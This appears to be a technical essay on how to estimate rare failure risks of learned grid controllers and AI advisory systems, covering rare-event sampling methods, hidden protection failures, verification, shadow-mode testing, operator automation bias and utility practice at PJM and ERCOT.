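N-1 analysis covers single failures by listing all of them, but this approach becomes impractical for combinations. A grid with n elements has n(n − 1) / 2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2) / 6 triples, so 10,000 elements give about 50 million pairs and 167 billion triples. At one second per simulation, the pairs would take 19 months on one processor and the triples 5,300 years. Those times are for a single pattern of generation and demand, which changes throughout the day.

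Detailed simulation is much slower. In *Counterfactual Screening of Rare Secondary Overloads in Power Grids*, Almada, Pagnier and colleagues (2026) report that an electromagnetic-transient program takes about half a minute to simulate one second on a reduced 240-node model of the western North American grid.

Researchers can list all the pairs if the model is simple enough. *Cascading Failures and Critical Infrastructures in Future Renewable European Power Systems* (2026) simulates every pair of line failures in a model of Europe's grid that meets the N-1 rule, excluding only lines whose loss alone would split the grid. After each pair fails, the simulation removes overloaded lines and recalculates the flows until the overloads stop or the grid separates. But it gives all pairs equal weight and does not treat common-cause failures separately. Even a complete list provides little information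 about risk without the probability of each pair. Two circuits that depend on the same communications module, as in Chile, are far more likely to fail together than two lines at opposite ends of a continent.

Dangerous combinations of failures are also rare, so random sampling is an inefficient way to find them. Rezaei, Hines and Eppstein (2014), in *Estimating Cascading Failure Risk with Random Chemistry*, studied a model of the Polish grid with 2,896 lines and transformers. In an exhaustive search, 540 of the 4.2 million possible pairs of failures cut off at least 5 per cent of demand. They estimated that another 64,000 of the four billion possible triples would do so without containing a harmful pair. Testing 10,000 random triples would give about a 15 per cent chance of finding at least one of those 64,000.

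### Plain simulation and its cost

In plain simulation, engineers draw faults, weather and demand according to their real probabilities, run the controller, and count how often the grid fails. If the true probability of failure is p, the relative error of the estimate after N runs is about √((1 − p) / (pN)). Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative error of 10 per cent therefore takes about 100 million runs, of which only about 100 end in failure.

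Plain simulation is enough to measure how often today's learned controllers fail, because they fail frequently. The controller by Krame Kadurha and colleagues failed in 19 of 208 test weeks, and plain simulation can measure a rate like that to within about 22 per cent. Faster methods become useful when a controller fails thousands of times less often.

Published stress tests are small by this standard. *Data-Assimilation-Assisted Reinforcement Learning for Power Grid Control under Load Uncertainty* (2026) tests five trained controllers on ten patterns of demand, making 50 runs for each way of supplying the controllers with load information. The test exaggerates load swings by 40 per cent, a figure the researchers chose using separate data before they looked at the results they wanted to compare. Even if all 50 runs had succeeded, the failure rate could be as high as 6 per cent. If the demand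 pattern decides the outcome, the test has only ten independent cases, and the failure rate could be as high as 26 per cent.

*PowerZooJax* (2026), a set of test problems for learned controllers, separates routine tests from stress tests such as higher demand, cooling trouble in data centres and reduced backup generation. The stress tests are good for finding weaknesses, but they do not give a probability of failure, because that also depends on how often each stress occurs on a real grid.

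### Importance sampling

Importance sampling makes dangerous events common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards.

1. Choose altered probabilities under which failures happen often.
2. Draw each run x from the altered probabilities, q(x), instead of the real ones, r(x).
3. Give the run a weight w(x) = r(x) / q(x), which is small if the run was much more likely in the simulation than in reality.
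4. Add the weights of the runs that ended in failure and divide by the total number of runs: p̂ = (1/N) × Σ w(xᵢ)I(xᵢ), where I is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a blackout happens only if two particular lines fail independently in the same hour, each with a probability of one in a thousand, so that the blackout has a probability of one in a million. An engineer raises each line's failure probability to one half in the simulation, and both lines then fail in about a quarter of the runs. Each of those runs has a weight of (0.001 / 0.5)² = 0.000004, and multiplying this by a quarter gives the true probability of one in a million. About 300 runs are enough for a 10 per cent error.

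That gain depends on knowing which lines can cause the blackout. Suppose two other lines, whose failure probabilities the engineer left at one in a thousand, would cause the same blackout if they failed together. The true probability is then two in a million, but the second pair would almost certainly not fail together in any of the 300 runs. The estimate would settle near one in a million, with no sign of the error in the results.

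Adaptive methods are meant to learn from earlier tests which cases to try next. Almada and colleagues, one of whom works for Israel's system operator, tested such a method on a common fault, a short circuit on one of a line's three phases. Protection equipment briefly disconnects that phase and then reconnects it. Usually nothing more happens, but the resulting power swing can occasionally overload a distant line or transformer.

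They replaced the detailed simulation with a simplified model that takes about 0.19 seconds per run. They tuned it on 1,150 detailed simulations of faults on 25 lines and checked it on 25 other lines. The average relative error in the predicted state on those other lines was about 10 per cent, compared with 24 to 40 per cent before tuning. The sampler then ran 20 rounds of 250 simulations. After each round, it shifted the choice of faults and their durations towards those in the 25 runs with the most overload. A final batch of new runs gave the estimate.

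| Overload time, added up across the network | Adaptive estimate | Plain estimate | Adaptive runs | Plain runs | Saving in computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 5.60% | 5.61% | 30,000 | 125,000 | 5.0 times |
| Over 0.5 seconds | 2.63% | 2.64% | 45,000 | 175,000 | 4.4 times |
| Over 5 seconds | 0.77% | 0.79% | 110,000 | 250,000 | 2.3 times |
| Over 10 seconds | 0.27% | 0.29% | 160,000 | 300,000 | 2.0 times |

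These probabilities apply once a fault has occurred. The saving shrank as the event became rarer, which is when engineers need it most, and the size of the saving mostly reflects how many runs each method received. Almada and colleagues' own analysis of the variance favoured plain sampling at the ten-second threshold, so the twofold saving came from doing fewer runs, with no gain in precision per run. The theory allows much larger gains, but this study did not achieve them, even on a reduced model with one type of fault and no learned controller.

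### Splitting a rare failure into stages

Splitting uses the fact that many failures develop gradually. López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, sets out the procedure for wireless networks, and the steps are the same for a grid:

1. Choose a measure of how close the system is to failure, such as the number of lines lost, and mark several levels on it.
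2. Start a fixed number of runs, M, and continue each one until it reaches the first level or runs out of time.
3. Save the complete state of every run that reached the level, and drop the rest.
4. Copy the saved states at random until there are M runs again, and continue each copy with fresh random events.
5. Repeat for each level, then multiply together the fractions that got through.

Suppose a blackout has a probability of one in a million, and a simulation reaches it through six levels, each passed by a tenth of the runs. The relative variance of the estimated probability is roughly the sum of (1 − pₖ) / (pₖM) over the levels, where pₖ is the fraction of runs that pass level k and M is the number of runs at each level. Here that is 6 × 0.9 / (0.1 × M), or 54 / M. A standard error of 10 per cent means a relative variance of 0.01, so M is 5,400 and the six levels take 32,400 runs. Plain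 simulation needs about 3,000 times as many runs for the same error.

This is an ideal case. The formula does not account for the resemblance between copies of the same saved run, and nobody knows in advance where to place the levels so that a tenth of the runs will pass each one. *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes that the method's efficiency depends strongly on this placement. The method does work on simulated grids. *Splitting Method for Speedy Simulation of Cascading Blackouts* (Kim, Bucklew and Dobson, 2013) used it to estimate the distribution of blackout sizes and reported that it could quickly compute large blackouts that were otherwise inaccessible.

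Splitting can also miss a whole type of failure because of the measure chosen. If the levels count overloaded lines, a run heading for a collapse like Spain's may never reach the first level and so be dropped, because its lines are lightly loaded and its voltage is high. Splitting also gains little when a failure has no early stages, as in Chile, where the relays opened a healthy line without any build-up on the grid.

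For a learned controller, the saved state has to include the controller's memory as well as the grid's flows and voltages. Engineers can reuse these states. López proposes restarting each one under different control policies and comparing how often the failure progresses under each. On a grid, engineers could use the same few thousand near-disasters to compare a learned controller with a fixed rule, or with doing nothing.

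### Searching for the worst case

Engineers can also search directly for conditions under which the controller fails. One simple method starts with a large set of outages that causes a blackout and removes a few at a time, putting them back if the blackout no longer occurs. It ends with a small set in which every outage is needed to cause the blackout.

Rezaei and colleagues used a search for such minimal sets to estimate risk. The search turned up more repeats as fewer new sets remained, so they used the rate of repeats to estimate how many were left. Three separate searches each converged on 540 harmful pairs, the number that the exhaustive search confirmed. On their two test grids, the method was at least 100 times faster than plain simulation, with no measurable bias.

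Rezaei and colleagues also found that halving the failure probability of just three lines would have cut the risk of large cascades on the Polish model by a third. Risk sometimes fell as demand rose, so a test programme that concentrates on the busiest hours could miss the most dangerous ones. However, they assumed that the initial outages were independent, which leaves out common-cause failures.

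*Real-Time Dynamic N-1 Screening* (2026) describes a related approach that searches for the most probable path to a failure and concentrates sampling around it. An earlier study using similar methods, *Real-Time Stochastic Assessment of Dynamic N-1 Grid Contingencies* (2025), leaves out voltage regulation and changes to generation, so even an efficient search of its model could not have found the sequence that blacked out Spain.

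A search for failures can give engineers a specific problem to fix, but it may find none only because it didn't test the conditions that cause them.

### A failure the model leaves out

All of these methods estimate how often the *modelled* grid fails. Suppose the estimate is one blackout per million days, or one every 2,700 years, with an error of 10 per cent. Suppose also that the model leaves out an inverter fault that causes a blackout once in 10,000 days. The true probability is then 0.000001 + 0.0001 = 0.000101 per day, about a hundred times the estimate, or one blackout every 27 years on average.

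A hundred times as many runs would reduce the stated error from 10 to 1 per cent, but the estimate would still be just as wrong. Better sampling would produce the same wrong estimate in less time. Operators would also be slow to discover the error from experience, since there is a 69 per cent chance of ten years passing without the blackout.

Almada and colleagues give the same warning about their own results. The two columns of estimates in the table agree closely, but both come from the simplified model, so their agreement confirms the sampling but does not test how well the model matches a detailed simulation. They also checked the model's average state, whereas the probability of a long overload depends on errors near the threshold, which could be much worse. They applied the model to faults on 329 lines after comparing it with detailed simulations on only 50.

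Engineers usually hope that any failure they have missed is smaller than the one omitted in this example, but such omissions have happened with the solar plants in Texas and California.

### Why past blackouts understate the next one

A controller's average performance can also mislead, because blackout sizes vary so much. They often follow something closer to a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a size x is (m / x)^α, where m is the smallest size in the data and α sets how quickly large blackouts become rare. If α is 1, the chance of exceeding a size falls tenfold when the size grows tenfold, so with m at 100 megawatts, one blackout in ten exceeds 1,000 megawatts. If sizes instead followed an exponential distribution with an average of 100 megawatts, only about one in 22,000 would.

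Evidence for such heavy tails comes from high-voltage and local networks. *The statistical spread of transmission outages on a fast protection time scale* (2024) groups connected line outages that started in the same minute on two transmission systems, and finds that the number of lines in each group approximately follows a power law. *Logarithmic resilience risk metrics that address the huge variations in blackout cost* (2025) uses outage records from five utilities in the north-eastern and midwestern United States. The distribution it fits to blackout costs has a tail so heavy that its mean is infinite. Every real blackout has a finite cost, but with a tail this heavy the average of past costs jumps with each new record event and never settles down.

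*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026) deals with this by cutting the curve off at the largest possible blackout, which it argues has probably not happened yet. Extending a trend beyond the data is uncertain, as the paper acknowledges, but leaving out the largest events means assuming that they cannot happen. *Heavy tails in dynamic flow networks* (2026) gives theoretical grounds for expecting them, deriving power-law tails from a mathematical model in which overloaded lines fail completely.

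Suppose a utility is comparing controllers, and a learned one avoids 1,000 megawatt-hours of small outages every year but adds a one per cent yearly chance of a national blackout that would cut 500,000 megawatt-hours of supply. On average the learned controller does harm, because the added risk amounts to an expected loss of 5,000 megawatt-hours a year. Yet there is a 90 per cent chance that its first ten years would show only the benefit. A competition score averaged over 208 simulated weeks can miss a rare blackout in the same way.

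### Protection that fails when it is needed

Many large blackouts involve a defect that existed long before the blackout began. Chen, Thorp and Dobson (2005) describe a hidden failure as an undetected defect in a relay that has no effect until the grid enters an abnormal state. *The Risk of Hidden Failures to the United States* (2021) lists the main causes as faulty relay hardware, bad connections, wrong settings, unsuitable protection schemes and operators' errors. *A stochastic study of hidden failures in power system protection* (1999) examines five major disturbances in western North America, including the one on 10 August 1996. False trips of line relays or generator protection played a part in all five.

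PSERC (2002), a research centre run by several American universities, attributes hidden failures to the choice to design relays that disconnect every fault, even if they sometimes disconnect healthy equipment too. The paired relays in Chile worked this way. The grid can usually withstand the loss of one healthy line, but it may not when it is under stress.

Misoperations of protection systems are common enough to count. WECC's *Indicator Dashboard Report Q4 2025* records 53 misoperations in 1,223 operations in the western grid that quarter, a rate of 4.3 per cent. Bernhagen's *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration* reports a rate of nearly 6 per cent in 2024, the lowest in six years, for the region of MRO, which oversees reliability in part of central North America. Unnecessary trips are by far the largest category. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's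 *NERC MISOPS* notes that misoperations have made most cascading outages worse.

If a disturbance involves 20 relays and each has a 4.3 per cent chance of misoperating, there is a 58 per cent chance that at least one will. A simulator in which protection always works therefore leaves out the misoperations that occur in most large disturbances.

Adding independent relay failures to the simulator would help, but probably not enough. PSERC reports that major disturbances have involved six or seven unlikely events. If six events were independent and each had a probability of one in a hundred, all six would occur together once in a trillion opportunities. Real disturbances happen far more often because the stress from one failure exposes hidden defects that cause the next. A good test would make relays more likely to misoperate as the grid moves away from normal operating conditions. Nobody knows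 exactly how much more likely, since engineers cannot count defects that are still hidden.

### Replays, proofs and real equipment

Other tests can reveal errors that a simulation hides, though each has gaps of its own.

| Test | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Event replay | How the controller responds to a real emergency, with the data that were available then | How the real grid would have behaved after the controller acted differently |
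| Formal verification | That a mathematical description of the controller obeys a limit for every input in a stated range | That the description, the range or the limit is right |
| Hardware-in-the-loop test | How real devices and their software behave, including delays and lost messages | Whether the simulated grid around them is right, or how often very rare failures occur |
| Shadow mode | Whether the controller copes with live data and makes sensible proposals | How the grid would have responded to those proposals |

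Engineers can test a controller by replaying recorded disturbances, as they do to validate models. The recording should include the errors in the original data. A replay of the Ohio blackout would give the controller the same frozen alarms and out-of-date line statuses, to test whether it detected that the Harding–Chamberlin line was out of service. If the controller then disconnected 1,500 megawatts of customers, which the operators never did, the rest of the recording would no longer apply, and a model would have to simulate what followed. As in model validation, a fair test also needs events that the developers have not used for tuning.

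Formal verification can prove a limit on how bad a controller's results can be, which testing sampled readings cannot do, however many are tested. Suppose a very small neural network reads a line's flow, F, and cuts a wind farm's output by max(0, F − 100) megawatts. The line's limit is 100 megawatts, and each megawatt cut takes 0.6 megawatts off the line. The network has one unit, which is either off or on. When F is below 100, the unit is off and the line stays within its limit. When the unit is on, the flow after the cut is F − 0.6(F − 100), or 0.4F + 60. This rises with F, so for readings up to 120 megawatts, the flow after the cut is at most 108 megawatts, an overload of 8.

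A neural network with 50 units that can each be on or off has up to 2⁵⁰ combinations, more than a thousand trillion. Optimisation software can rule out most of them without checking each one, but the work still grows quickly as units are added. *Neural Networks for AC Optimal Power Flow* (2025) reports that exact methods usually suit only moderately sized networks with linear constraints, and only after training. The networks in that paper choose generator settings for one set of conditions at a time. Proving that a controller stays safe over a week of decisions, with faults occurring between them, is much harder.

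Some researchers combine proofs on small grids with ordinary tests on larger ones. *A New Neural Network Paradigm for Scalable and Generalizable Stability Analysis* (2025) does this for a neural network that assesses whether a grid is stable, and argues that enough successes make the network's validity on medium-sized grids almost assured. However reasonable, this extrapolation is less certain than a proof.

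Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the real system may differ. Larger computers do not solve this problem. If cutting a megawatt at the wind farm reduces the flow on the real line by only 0.5 megawatts, the worst flow is 110 megawatts, even though the proof of a 108-megawatt maximum contains no mistake.

A hardware-in-the-loop test connects a real device to a simulated grid. The simulator calculates voltages and currents in real time and sends them to the device as electrical signals. The device responds as it would in a substation, and the simulator includes that response in its next calculation. Engineers do not need to know the device's software, so the test can reveal a trip mechanism that the manufacturer left out of its model of the device. In Chile, such a test might have exposed the relays' fault if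 someone had thought to interrupt and restore their communications.

Tests with the real device are slow because it cannot run faster than real time. At one test a minute, 100 million tests would take 190 years. The 32,400 runs of the splitting example would take only 22 days, but splitting requires copying the system in the middle of a disturbance, and engineers usually can't copy the complete internal state of a physical relay. These tests are therefore best for checking chosen cases, including the worst ones that a faster simulation has found.

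### What shadow mode never reveals

In shadow mode, the controller receives live data and records its decisions, but nobody carries them out. This is a safe way to find out whether the controller crashes, misreads missing data, responds too slowly or proposes something plainly dangerous. The test also uses real grid conditions instead of a researcher's estimate of them.

Suppose a line with a limit of 100 megawatts is carrying 108. The controller proposes cutting a wind farm's output by 13.3 megawatts, which its model predicts will bring the line down to 100. The operator switches another line into service instead, and the flow falls to 95. The log contains the controller's proposal and the grid's response to the operator's action, so nobody learns whether the cut would have brought the flow to 100, left it at 101 or tripped the wind farm.

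The gap widens with each decision. Five minutes later, the controller starts from the 95 megawatts that the operator achieved, not from the state its own action would have produced. It makes 288 decisions a day, each starting from a state the operators produced. A controller whose small mistakes would add up over an afternoon could look good throughout, because the operators keep correcting the grid between its decisions.

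When the controller and the operator choose the same action, the grid's response tests the controller's prediction, but delegating the decision would have changed nothing. When they disagree, engineers can simulate the controller's choice in a digital twin, but the result is only as accurate as the twin. In Spain, a controller in shadow mode might have recommended against reconnecting lines on the morning of the blackout. The log would have recorded that recommendation, but not whether following it would have kept the voltage down.

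A year in shadow mode also contains few emergencies. If there were two and the controller's proposals looked right in both, its true failure rate in emergencies could still be as high as 78 per cent, because a controller that fails that often has a 5 per cent chance of getting both right.

A system operator can get the missing responses only by letting the controller act. It could start with actions that are safe to take or skip, such as cutting one wind farm by 5 megawatts on a calm day. If it chose at random when to let the controller make the cut, it could measure the effect directly by comparing the flow with and without the cut. But a response measured with 5-megawatt cuts on calm days may not hold for a 200-megawatt cut when voltage is already rising and nearby plants are close to tripping.

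## Control-room systems that advise and leave the decision to the operator

Advisory systems go one step further than shadow mode, because operators see the software's proposals and can act on them. A bad proposal harms the grid only if an operator accepts it. This protection depends on operators having enough time and information to recognise a bad proposal, and on their still checking after hundreds of good ones.

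Control-room operators need help handling alarms and data. *Generative AI for Power Grid Operations* (Choi, Jain and colleagues, 2024) estimates that operators in Texas can face more than 100,000 alarms a day, or more than one a second, in an emergency like the winter storm of 2021, compared with about 1,000 on an average day. The estimate is based on the number of components in the network, not on a count of alarms. CIGRE, an international association of grid engineers, lists data overload and operators' growing mental workload among the problems that AI could ease.

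### How eGridGPT would answer an operator

Choi and colleagues describe eGridGPT, an NREL design for an assistant built around a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to generate text. Such a model is trained on historical data, which does not show which lines are in service now. The design therefore adds an "orchestrator", a program that selects which control-room tool to run next and passes on the results.

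1. An operator types a question, for instance about what would happen if a certain line failed.
2. The orchestrator writes a short program that collects the relevant files and runs a simulation with the operator's inputs.
3. If the simulation predicts cascading outages, the orchestrator writes another program to look for a remedy, such as changing the output of generators or switching a line.
4. A digital twin simulates the proposed remedy.
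5. A display shows the options together with the data that bear on them, so the operator does not have to search through eight monitors.
6. The operator decides what to do.

The design uses a simulator for the physics, which makes sense given the known weaknesses of language models. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists several, including too little training data about power engineering and poor adaptation to physical principles.

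But the simulation can only run the checks that the orchestrator requests. In the three-line example, one line has failed and the other two carry 105 megawatts each. Suppose eGridGPT recommends cutting the distant wind farm's output by 10 megawatts. The twin predicts 100 megawatts on each line, which is within the limit, and the display shows that the overload has gone. The grid still fails the N-1 rule, because another fault would put 200 megawatts on the last line. If the orchestrator ran a load-flow calculation but no contingency analysis, the results would not show the operator this risk.

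The same thing could happen if the orchestrator's program fetched an old file or simulated the loss of the wrong line. A display could guard against this by showing which outage the tool simulated and how old its data were. Choi and colleagues suggest people could follow the system's reasoning through the messages its parts exchange. A log of the files, inputs and results would be better evidence than an explanation from the language model, which can write a convincing reason for a bad recommendation.

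### What NREL demonstrated

The twin in this design is a simulator called RTAG (Real-Time Analytics for Grids), which NREL built on control-room software from GE. Its model of the western North American grid dates from 2019 and has 8,387 substations, 3,526 generating units and 265 remedial action schemes. RTAG can replay years of recorded data from that grid, and some days of data from a larger model of the eastern one. This makes it far more realistic than the competition grids, but because it replays recordings, it is closer to a snapshot twin than to a model synchronized with a live network.

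In *Digital Twin + AI*, Choi, Jain and Zhang (2024) present one demonstration, in which software automatically checks contingency violations. Contingency analysis sometimes fails to find a solution for an outage. This may mean that the real grid would collapse, or only that the calculation ran into numerical trouble, and an engineer has to find out which. According to earlier slides by Choi, Jain and Zhang, the software reproduces the unsolved cases in a second copy of the model, evaluates each one and classifies it as having no issue, a controlled loss of demand and generation, or an uncontrolled loss.

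That would save engineers time in an emergency, when unsolved cases pile up. It is also conventional automated simulation, which does not need a language model. The earlier slides label the orchestrator and the display as drafts, and the sample request, an animation of solar output during an eclipse, as "futuristic".

The later report adds a case study in which five language-model agents negotiate a plan to reduce demand at peak hours. Three represent a utility, the market and consumers, one looks for flaws, and one summarises the discussion. Their plan met the limit on demand. Since software played every part, the result is little evidence of whether real customers would agree to the plan or follow it.

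These demonstrations do not measure how often eGridGPT's recommendations are right or whether operators make better decisions with it. eGridGPT also did not control a grid, and one of the slides reads "Final Decision Belongs to Operator, Not AI".

### When the same twin trains and checks the software

Choi and colleagues propose using the digital twin to generate training data for situations that have no recordings, check the AI's answers, and supply operators with remedies that have passed the check. Using one twin for all three saves work but creates a common-cause failure, because an error in the twin could affect all of them.

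Software trained in a digital twin built from Spain's grid rules could learn to recommend reconnecting lines at 425 kilovolts, and a simulation in the same twin would then show no plants tripping. An operator who saw the recommendation and the simulation agree might reasonably take them for two separate pieces of evidence, although both depend on the same twin.

An operator who remembered that a plant had tripped at 420 kilovolts the previous month could still reject the advice. The best reason for keeping a person in the decision is that they may know something the model lacks. This safeguard works only if the operator has that knowledge, and a display that shows only the "relevant" data could make it harder to acquire.

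A proposal to let generative AI fill in missing measurements has the same problem. During training, engineers hide part of the grid data and the software learns to reconstruct it. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that conventional state estimation already solves about 99.9 per cent of cases in transmission control rooms, typically within 60 seconds, so the main benefit would be on local networks with few meters. But software trained mostly on days when every line was working will probably fill in normal-looking values when one is out of service. Displays should therefore mark filled-in values as estimates.

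Choi and colleagues want independent audits and certification before AI takes a larger role in control rooms, and suggest benchmarks such as passing NERC's exam for system operators. The exam would test the software on procedures, but it would be a weak test of whether the software can detect a false breaker reading. The other benchmarks they propose, on tasks such as state estimation and contingency analysis, therefore matter more.

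### What PJM and ERCOT use

PJM operates the grid in all or part of 13 US states and the District of Columbia. Walter, Cabezas and colleagues (2024) write in *Insights from PJM Interconnection’s Exploration of Artificial Intelligence* that AI can help PJM's control-room staff decide quickly, but that people must still oversee it because situations arise that the models were not trained on.

Their clearest example is a violent windstorm in 2022, when PJM ordered AEP to disconnect customers to avoid cascading outages. PJM's tools and procedures are suited to a single contingency that overloads a single element. That day, PJM faced 16 transmission outages and ten contingencies, and had to respect several limits at once. Treating each limit separately can disconnect more customers than necessary. For example, if one overload requires a cut of 100 megawatts and another requires 80, disconnecting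 the same customers may relieve both, so a total cut of 100 may be enough instead of 180.

Researchers at PJM developed a method that calculates the cut for all the limits together and uses machine learning to suggest alternative groups of local circuits to disconnect. The method passed its tests, but PJM concluded that, if it adopted the method, an operator would have to verify each plan before sending it to a transmission company.

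PJM abandoned other projects for more ordinary reasons. A model that forecast power exchanges with neighbouring grids performed very well on some connections, but PJM had no staff assigned to maintain it. Another project could show disturbances in demand as a storm crossed a region, but operators could not tell from the pattern how to respond. A third used outage tickets to predict when new equipment would be switched on. Each company wrote its tickets differently, so the text needed too much preparation, and PJM left the task to people.

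A useful model can become inaccurate without any fault in its code. During the pandemic restrictions of March to May 2020, weekday peak demand in PJM's area fell by an average of 10.4 per cent, and relationships that models had learned from earlier years no longer held. Walter and colleagues warn that a model's accuracy can decline gradually, which makes it hard to decide when to retrain it or fall back on another system. An operator using the model's advice would have the same difficulty.

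ERCOT reports that it uses machine learning to forecast how much energy batteries hold and how much power large flexible customers will draw. The forecasting tools update every hour and average the results of seven types of model, with a separate neural network for some extreme weather. ERCOT is also developing a tool to find errors in market prices, some of which its existing rule-based checks could miss for more than six months. These tools give people information but do not switch anything on the grid.

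ERCOT lists recommending emergency actions with language models, such as disconnecting customers, only as a potential use. The same list includes finding the source of an oscillation, which could have helped in Spain, where operators needed to tell a natural swing from one driven by a single plant. ERCOT says adoption has been slow partly because AI decisions are hard to explain, and that much of its own data is incomplete, inconsistent and difficult to access. ISON's *AI in Power Systems* (2024), a brief from an international network of system operators, likewise describes research on decision support as being at the scoping stage.

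### The American projects of July 2026

The U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) names the first awards in a national programme to speed up research with AI. Universities lead 168 of the 278 projects, national laboratories 87, companies 19 and non-profit organisations four, according to the American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear is prominent in Genesis Mission projects*. The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), formerly NREL, received 12 awards (NLR, 2026).

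Siemens Energy is working with Los Alamos National Laboratory, the University of Virginia and the Orlando Utilities Commission on the project closest to a control room. Although its title includes the words "Autonomous Topology Control at Scale", the trade magazine POWER reports that operators will review every recommendation before anyone acts on it. The software will suggest ways to switch lines and other equipment to relieve congestion, the task that most of the competition agents learned. It will rank its suggestions by risk, technical limits and the operators' preferences.

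The first phase is meant to produce an open-source prototype, test it against ordinary power-flow calculations, and show that it can give faster recommendations that operators will accept. Acceptance is an ambiguous measure. For example, Spanish operators would probably have accepted advice to reconnect lines during the oscillations because their agreed protocol called for it, and software that learned their preferences might have ranked that action first.

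Hendrik Hamann of Brookhaven National Laboratory described another approach in a speech at the summit where the Department of Energy announced the awards. His teams train models on voltages, power flows and frequencies to estimate a scenario's result without solving the physical equations each time. He said this could be up to a thousand times as fast and could cut some studies for connecting data centres from months to minutes. The extra speed would be valuable because operators today examine only a handful of scenarios out of possibly billions. A planner can recheck the worst results with a conventional simulation before building anything, but an operator in an emergency may have to act on the estimate without that check.

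Other awards cover electromagnetic-transient simulation, AI agents for local networks, and the safety limits of AI in live operations. POWER notes that nearly all of the 278 awards fund a first phase to test whether an idea deserves more money, and that none puts AI in charge of a grid.

### Whether there is time to ask

Supporters of autonomy argue that human approval takes too long. RAND, an American research organisation, describes a grid that increasingly operates second by second, much faster than people can respond. Siemens, which sells grid software, says a unified model and digital twin let companies run their networks closer to the technical limits, and calls this a foundation for autonomous grids. Running closer to the limits also leaves less time to correct a mistake, so using a twin this way can create a need for autonomous control.

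The Iberian grid collapsed in under 90 seconds, too fast for operators to discuss a response. Control-room software would also have struggled to respond in time. Measurements arrive every four to ten seconds, according to Choi and colleagues, and state estimation can take up to 60. In the worst case, at most 20 seconds would remain for simulating remedies and carrying one out. Removing the operator would save the time needed to read and approve a recommendation, but not the 70 seconds spent on measurement and state estimation. An event that fast calls for devices that act automatically on local measurements, such as the reactors that France can connect without an operator.

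In slower events, operator approval takes up little of the available time. In 2003, FirstEnergy had an hour between the loss of its first line and the start of the wider cascade. If an advisory system had correctly recommended disconnecting 1,500 megawatts of customers, the advice would still have been useful after an operator had spent five minutes checking it. It would have been harder to persuade someone to black out part of Cleveland on a computer's recommendation when no alarm had sounded.

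People who want operators to keep the final say argue that operators may know facts the model leaves out. For example, a plan for disconnecting customers may look efficient in the model, but the operator knows that one circuit supplies a hospital whose backup generator is under repair. RAND also warns that AI could behave erratically in an emergency that is poorly represented in its training data.

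Human operators also face unfamiliar emergencies. Spanish operators had never dealt with a cascade driven by rising voltage, and their experience led them to actions that raised it further. But people can consult other sources of information. In 2003, MISO staff found the error in their model by telephoning PJM. An advisory system that presents one recommendation and a countdown makes such a call less likely, while one that flags measurements that may be wrong could prompt it.

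A contributor to Energy Central, a website for the power industry, takes the stricter view that the grid needs complete certainty, and that nobody can be certain an AI agent able to disconnect a line in an emergency will never act on an emergency that does not exist. No relay or operator could meet that standard, as the false trip in Chile showed. But the argument does identify a real difference, because engineers can list the conditions that should trigger a relay and limit the damage if it acts by mistake, and they cannot do this for an agent that may take any action.

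### When approval becomes a habit

Supporters of autonomy also argue that an operator who approves hundreds of good recommendations eventually clicks "OK" without checking. If so, the approval step adds delay and gives little protection.

In its November 2024 white paper on AI in real-time operations, NERC leaves the final decision with the operator but warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over other evidence. It also warns that an operator may lose awareness of the grid's condition and then have to take control at the worst moment.

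A calculation shows how much the first problem can matter. Suppose an adviser makes 20 recommendations a day and one in 200 is dangerous, so a dangerous one appears every ten days on average. If an attentive operator catches 90 per cent of these, one gets through every 100 days. If months of good advice reduce the share caught to 30 per cent, one gets through about every 14 days.

If engineers improve the software until only one recommendation in 2,000 is dangerous, the operator sees a dangerous one every 100 days, gets almost no practice at spotting them, and may catch none. In that case, a dangerous recommendation gets through every 100 days, as often as with the worse software and the attentive operator. An engineer who assumed that the operator would still catch 90 per cent would expect one to get through every 1,000 days.

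Automation bias can also lead operators not to act. In 2003 FirstEnergy's operator dismissed two telephone warnings from AEP because he had no alarms. An advisory system that gives no warning could have the same effect, even if the reason is that its data feed has stopped.

Choi and colleagues propose using explanations to build operators' trust. Explanations help if they let the operator find mistakes, for example by showing that a recommendation assumes a certain line is in service, but do harm if they only make the advice more persuasive. The useful measure is therefore how often operators reject bad recommendations, which can't be determined from an acceptance rate.

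A system operator could use a training simulator to test whether the adviser's mistakes mislead control-room staff. It would give experienced staff a normal shift's work with the adviser, include a few wrong recommendations without saying which, and compare their decisions with those of staff working without it. The wrong recommendations should resemble real errors, such as a remedy based on an outdated line status. Repeating the test after six months would show whether operators had become less careful. Asking them to choose an action before seeing the software's choice might keep them in practice, although it would take longer.

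Operators need a separate skill to take back control from software. Suppose software has been managing flows on its own for three hours and has moved six lines, cut four wind farms and nearly emptied two batteries when it meets conditions outside its limits. The operator has to understand the new layout, find out why the software stopped, and know that the batteries can no longer help. Advisory software makes this easier because the operator approved each step, but an operator who approved them by habit may remember few of them. A handover test should start in the middle of such a shift, because starting with a rested operator and a familiar grid leaves out the difficult part.

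### RAND's simulations of many AI users

Approving recommendations one at a time also does not show how the decisions of many companies will combine. Tapia, Colbert-Kelley and colleagues (2025) studied this with a simplified model of an electricity grid in a RAND working paper, *AI-Enhanced Decision-Making Capabilities in a Noncooperative Social Welfare Optimization Game*. The "operators" in their model are companies that either generate power or manage the demand of groups of customers, not control-room staff.

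Each company chooses how much power to produce or use, trying to increase its own payoff. The score for the whole grid is:

welfare = benefit of using power − cost of generating it − λ × |mismatch between supply and demand|

Because λ is large, a mismatch brings a large penalty for everyone. The companies take turns changing their choices, and faults in the communication network sometimes make one miss its turn.

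Tapia and colleagues then gave AI to a growing share of the companies. In separate versions, the AI let them decide more often, made them more reliable, made them more likely to pick the best option, or let them consider more options and information. Only the last version reduced welfare. With enough AI users, the grid settled into a stable but worse state.

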